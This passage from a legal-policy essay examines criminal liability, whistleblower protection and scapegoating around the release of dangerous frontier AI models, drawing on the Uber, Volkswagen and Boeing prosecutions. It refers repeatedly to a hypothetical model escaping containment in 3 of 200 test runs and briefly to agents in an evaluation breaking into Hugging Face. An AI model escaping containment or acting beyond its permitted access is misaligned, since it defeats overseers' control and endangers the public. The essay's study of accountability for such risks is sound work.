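A duty to test would let legislators keep the recklessness threshold without rewarding people for not knowing the risks. A regulator could require developers to run a specified containment test at least 200 times before each release and send the results to both the chief executive and the regulator. Knowingly releasing a model without the test would be an offence, regardless of what anyone believed about the danger. The chief executive in the release case could then no longer limit the test to 20 runs or say that he had heard only about open questions.

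Companies might stop at run 200 and ignore any danger that the regulator had not thought of. A duty also achieves little if nobody enforces it. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined 302 serious adverse events at a Canadian hospital, from before and after a 2019 law made reporting compulsory, and found no record that staff had reported any of them. The hospital said it had reported 76 others. Frontier AI would be easier to police, because an inspector could visit every company and compare its logs with its reports.

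#### Protecting people who report

An AI version of the aviation rule could protect anyone who reported a model's escape to the regulator within ten days, unless they had caused it on purpose. This would protect the engineer even if her own error had let the model out, but not the chief executive, whose offence would be releasing the model after the warning. Protecting the engineer from dismissal would require a separate whistleblower law.

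Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. An anonymous report from one of hundreds of thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but readers of a report that a new model had escaped in 3 of 200 runs would identify the company at once and the engineer soon afterwards. Protection for the person reporting would therefore have to work even when everyone knew who they were.

Exceptions to immunity also need careful drafting. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from prosecution for harm caused by their mistakes, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful or malicious misconduct. Criminal negligence is usually defined as gross negligence, so a prosecutor could still charge a nurse in Vaught's position by arguing that the exception applied. An engineer deciding whether to report an escape would want clearer protection.

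#### Limiting reports as evidence

American law already keeps some safety reports out of court. Victims of a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report in a lawsuit for damages. Since 2005, federal law has also protected many reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organizations, with a narrow exception for criminal cases. The underlying facts, such as flight recordings and medical records, remain available.

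A complete ban would be a mistake for AI, because the engineer's report is the best evidence of what the chief executive knew. A better rule would bar the use of a report against its author but allow its use against a manager who read it and released the model anyway. The engineer could then write down the figure of 3 in 200 without having it used against her.

The chief executive would still prefer not to receive it, so this rule would need to accompany a duty to test and report. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about some critical safety incidents. But a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the company probably would not have had to report the three escapes.

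## Will junior staff take the blame?

The engineer in the release case started every test run under her login and put her name on the report of the three escapes. The chief executive may have ordered the release in a conversation that nobody recorded. An investigator could trace her actions in an afternoon but might never learn what he knew. Critics of individual liability therefore fear that laws aimed at executives will mostly catch people like her.

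People are scapegoated when they take more blame than their control over events warrants, and rank is only a rough guide to who they are. A junior engineer who secretly deletes test results and is convicted of it is not a scapegoat, but a vice-president who goes to prison for a release he had no power to stop can be. Someone guilty of a real wrong can also carry blame that belongs partly to others.

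### Why blame moves down

Hands-on staff leave the clearest evidence. Computers store engineers' commands, code changes and detailed messages with names and times. Executives set budgets and deadlines and hear summaries, so they can often say that nobody told them about a problem.

Prosecutors often deliberately charge junior staff first, then offer them a lenient deal in return for testimony against a superior. This can work well, but if the witness dealt only with a middle manager, the case may not reach anyone more senior.

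The company also influences whom prosecutors charge, because it runs the internal investigation, hands over emails and makes staff available for interviews. Garrett (2015) warns in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* that the senior people who control these negotiations may stay out of trouble while lower-level employees are "thrown under the bus". In September 2015 the US Justice Department announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they provided all relevant facts about individual misconduct. This policy makes it harder to protect executives, but it also gives a company a strong reason to identify someone prosecutors can charge.

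Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied the 306 agreements in which federal prosecutors settled criminal cases with companies between 2001 and 2014, by deferring a prosecution or promising not to bring one. In 202 of them, about two-thirds, prosecutors charged no officer or employee. In the other 104 they charged 414 people, mostly middle managers. Chief executives (26), presidents (13), chief financial officers (28) and vice-presidents (59) together made up 30% of those charged.

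Prosecutors won 266 guilty pleas and 42 convictions at trial, but only 128 of those 308 people went to jail, for an average of 40 months. Another 52 people had their charges dismissed before trial, and 11 were acquitted. Garrett considers this 15% failure rate far higher than is typical in federal white-collar cases.

So usually nobody was held personally responsible, which is a different problem from scapegoating. The defendants' ranks also don't prove that prosecutors targeted people with little power. Chief executives were 6% of the people charged, far more than their share of any workforce. Scapegoating depends on whether the people charged had less control than others who were not charged, and Garrett's counts can't show that.

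### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, the person whose job was to watch it is an obvious person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the technology. The system's design and the news coverage of the accident can produce this pattern without anyone planning it.

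One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and managers had let a problem with a clogged pipe go on for weeks. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, though she thinks public blame can influence liability.

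An AI developer could create such a post without meaning to. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An engineer told to "monitor the agents" would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to spend ten seconds on each one. If she missed the message that mattered, the company could still point out that monitoring was her job.

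### Uber's safety driver

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the backup driver. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

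The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for a second, without alerting Vasquez, because Uber worried about false alarms. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In a simulation with that braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

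Vasquez controlled only whether she watched the road. She spent 34% of her time in the moving car looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her personal phone. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers said the show was only playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

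It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the work.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, warned executives that the software was dangerous and that the backup drivers lacked proper training, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He emailed the head of the self-driving division, other top executives and lawyers, Fortune (2018) reported.

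Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The county attorney found no grounds to charge Uber as a corporation, and her letter gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Stamp (2024) argues that Arizona should have prosecuted Uber for negligent homicide, and that the plea deal prevented a court from considering the company's part in the death.

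Vasquez did something seriously wrong, but the people who removed the second driver, left the emergency braking off and received Miller's email had more control over the danger than she did, and none of them was charged. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what could happen at an AI developer.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen installed software in millions of diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the head of drive-train electronics two years and seven months, according to AP News' *German court convicts 4 ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. heise online's *Emissions fraud* reports that during the trial the defendants blamed one another and the former chief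 executive, Martin Winterkorn, and described themselves as scapegoats. Engineers said they had warned their superiors about the legal risks, while executives said they had not realized it was fraud, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*.

German prosecutors charged Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, with fraud and market manipulation. In July 2025 the court suspended his trial because of his health, but it could resume the trial if he recovered (The Week, *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*, 2025). He had agreed in 2021 to pay Volkswagen €11 million. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of its subsidiary Audi, admitted fraud and received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine. Fortune (2024) described Stadler as the highest-ranking former executive convicted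 up to then.

The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence of scapegoating than it first appears. The four convicted managers were far from junior, and Winterkorn's trial stopped because he was ill, not for lack of evidence. Still, two department heads received prison terms while the head of Audi avoided prison.

Prosecutors charged only one person at Boeing after two 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Mark Forkner was the model's chief technical pilot, and his work included advising the Federal Aviation Administration on what training pilots would need. He was not a test pilot or an engineer. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency about MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in both crashes. They had an unusually good written record, a 2016 chat in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

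The last word of that message helped the defence. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had not told him about software changes, and that Boeing and government officials were using him to avoid blame, HeraldNet reported. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him after less than three days of testimony. One juror saw the affair more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to FLYING's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

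In 2021, the Justice Department settled with Boeing for $2.5 billion and said that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct (Reuters, 2022). Richard Reed, a former government safety engineer, told AviationPros that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was a scapegoat and a small part of a much bigger machine.

| Case | Whom prosecutors charged | Who escaped a charge or verdict | Outcome for individuals |
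|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 1 death | The safety driver | The company and its executives | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Volkswagen emissions fraud | Managers, engineers and two chief executives | Winterkorn, whose trial the court suspended | In the 2025 verdicts, two prison terms and two suspended sentences; suspended sentence and fine for Audi's former chief executive |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 346 deaths | The chief technical pilot | Senior management | Acquittal |

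These three cases are famous and not a random sample, but they suggest that blaming someone far from the decision can fail even as punishment. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* calls it a fundamental failure to target a "relatively mid-level employee" while senior officers and directors escaped. Jurors may be reluctant to convict someone who seems to be taking the blame for his bosses.

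### Reasons not to exempt junior staff

Exempting everyone below a certain level would protect junior staff, but it would also cover those who know exactly what they are doing. Volkswagen could not have cheated on emissions tests without people who were able to write the code. In 2017 a US court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had helped to design the software, to 40 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty and helped investigators.

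An exemption would also remove a reason for junior staff to refuse. Suppose the chief executive tells the engineer to delete the three escapes from the log. If she could go to prison for it, she has a strong motive to say no and an excuse he will find hard to argue with. An exemption would leave her conscience as her only reason to refuse, and would give him someone who can delete the entries without legal risk.

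Engineers at frontier AI developers also have more power than most employees, because they can easily find other jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But those employees acted together, and a developer would probably replace a single evaluation engineer who threatened to resign over three escapes.

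The better distinction is between kinds of conduct. Employees of any rank fully control whether they falsify a test result or lie to a regulator, so it is fair to hold them liable if they do. Liability for an unsafe release should depend on who could have decided differently. Garrett thinks that if prosecutors can prove only low-level staff guilty, it may be best to concentrate on the company.

### Designs that direct blame upwards

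Legislators could set a minimum rank for liability, require proof that the person had real authority, give a defence to people who objected in writing, or protect whistleblowers. The table applies each option to the release case, assuming a new law makes it a crime to release a model recklessly. "Exposed" means a prosecutor could charge the person but would still have to prove recklessness.

| Design | Chief executive | Chief technology officer | Head of safety | Engineer |
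|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rank | Exposed | Exposed, even if she had no say | Depends on the title | Exempt |
| Real authority and budget | Exposed | Exposed if the release needed her signature | Exempt without a veto | Exempt |
| Written-objection defence | Exposed | Exposed unless she objected | Protected if the advice to delay was in writing | Protected if a factual report counts |
| Whistleblower protection | Still exposed | Still exposed | Safer from dismissal, not from prosecution | Safer from dismissal, not from prosecution |

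#### A minimum rank

A rank threshold is easy to understand, and an engineer can tell on her first day that the offence does not apply to her. SB 1047 used one, requiring a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior. But companies choose their own titles. Some banks have thousands of vice-presidents, and a founder who makes every important decision might call himself an adviser.

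It is also hard to decide how senior someone must be to be held liable. If German law had restricted liability for the emissions fraud to members of Volkswagen's top management board, the head of diesel development, who received the longest of the 2025 sentences, would have been exempt. A low threshold would bring back the original problem, because managers who only passed on orders would be liable.

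#### Real authority and budget

A more accurate rule bases liability on what the person had the power to do. England's Court of Appeal took this approach in *R v Boal* (1992). While his boss was on holiday, Francis Boal, an assistant manager, was running a London bookshop when inspectors found serious breaches of fire-safety law. The statute made any "manager" of the company liable, and he pleaded guilty. The court quashed his conviction because it read "manager" to mean only people with the power to decide company policy.

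The responsible corporate officer doctrine also requires authority, but formal authority may be of little use without resources. A head of safety who has the right to stop a release, but only two staff and no computing power for tests, cannot judge well when to stop one. A statute could therefore require the prosecution to prove that the defendant had the power to stop or delay the release, and enough money, staff and information to know when to use it.

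The drawback is that executives can make it hard to tell who had authority. If a committee of nine approved the release, each member can say that the other eight would have gone ahead anyway. Legislators could deal with this by requiring the company to name in advance one person who makes the final decision on each release, as British banks must do for their main activities. In the invented case, that person would be the chief executive.

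#### A defence for people who objected

Company law already has something like a written-objection defence. Under the Delaware Code, directors can be personally liable for an unlawful dividend, but a director who dissented can avoid liability by having her dissent entered in the company's records. A similar rule for AI could protect any employee who described a danger in writing to someone with the power to stop the release, and who did not later help to hide the danger.

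This would partly reverse the incentive to avoid putting risks in writing. The engineer would protect herself by writing "3 escapes in 200 runs" and sending it to her managers. The statute should make clear that a factual report counts as an objection, because a new engineer may not feel able to tell a chief executive what to do.

Staff might protect themselves by objecting to everything. If 50 engineers send the same warning before each of 20 releases, the chief executive receives 1,000 warnings and cannot tell from them which release is dangerous. Requiring each objection to cite specific facts, such as a test result or a missing safeguard, would help. The defence would still do little for people who never learn of the danger, or for someone like Vasquez, whose own inattention helped cause the crash.

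Miller's email also shows that a written warning does not by itself shift blame to executives. Prosecutors could identify from it which executives had been warned, and they charged none of them.

#### Whistleblower protection

An engineer whose chief executive ignores her warning can lose her job if she goes over his head. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

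The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluation engineer and the head of safety would qualify, but a programmer in another team who noticed the escapes would not. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who has seen three escapes in a test cannot easily know whether they point to a risk that large. She would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had also broken its published safety framework.

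SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for these reports and to share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report is not shared with any officer or director accused in it. If the engineer used this channel, the board would eventually hear about the escapes, but the company could release the model before the next briefing.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a company punished an employee for such a report, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay.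 The bill would suit the engineer much better because she would only need to show a reasonable belief in a serious danger.

Neither law would stop a prosecutor from charging a whistleblower who took part in the wrongdoing, or stop a victim from suing her. An engineer whose mistake let a model escape would also need something like the protection pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

### The compliance officer as a new fall guy

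Many of these designs work better if the company names one person responsible for safety, but a company might name someone in order to have a person to blame. In *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), John Braithwaite reported that some American drug companies had what their executives called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The holder could expect to move sideways into a safer post after a period of faithful service.

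Regulators sometimes pursue compliance officers. Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company that fraudsters had used to collect payments from their victims. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial-crimes office imposed a $1 million penalty on him. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. The government argued that he had the authority to cut off outlets he knew to be involved in fraud and did not use it. If that is right, he was penalized for failures largely within his control. The prosecutions of security chiefs have worried people in similar jobs because many of them have no such authority.

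Certifications signed by subordinates carry the same risk at a lower level. Suppose that in the release case the company had named the head of safety as its responsible officer but left the final decision with the chief executive. After the hospital incident, the company's lawyers could say that the responsible officer had failed to make the release safe. The head of safety would have the written advice to delay as evidence, but might need years and a lot of money to clear their name.

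A law could make it harder to shift blame onto junior staff. It could state that naming a safety officer never reduces the liability of anyone who overrules her. South Korea's labour ministry similarly holds that, under the country's workplace-safety law, appointing a safety chief does not automatically excuse the chief executive. The law could also require anyone who overrules a safety officer to give written reasons and send a copy to the regulator. A chief executive would then have to write, for example, that he knew of 3 escapes in 200 runs and was releasing the model anyway. He might decide to wait. If he did not, investigators would have a document with his name on it as well as the engineer's.
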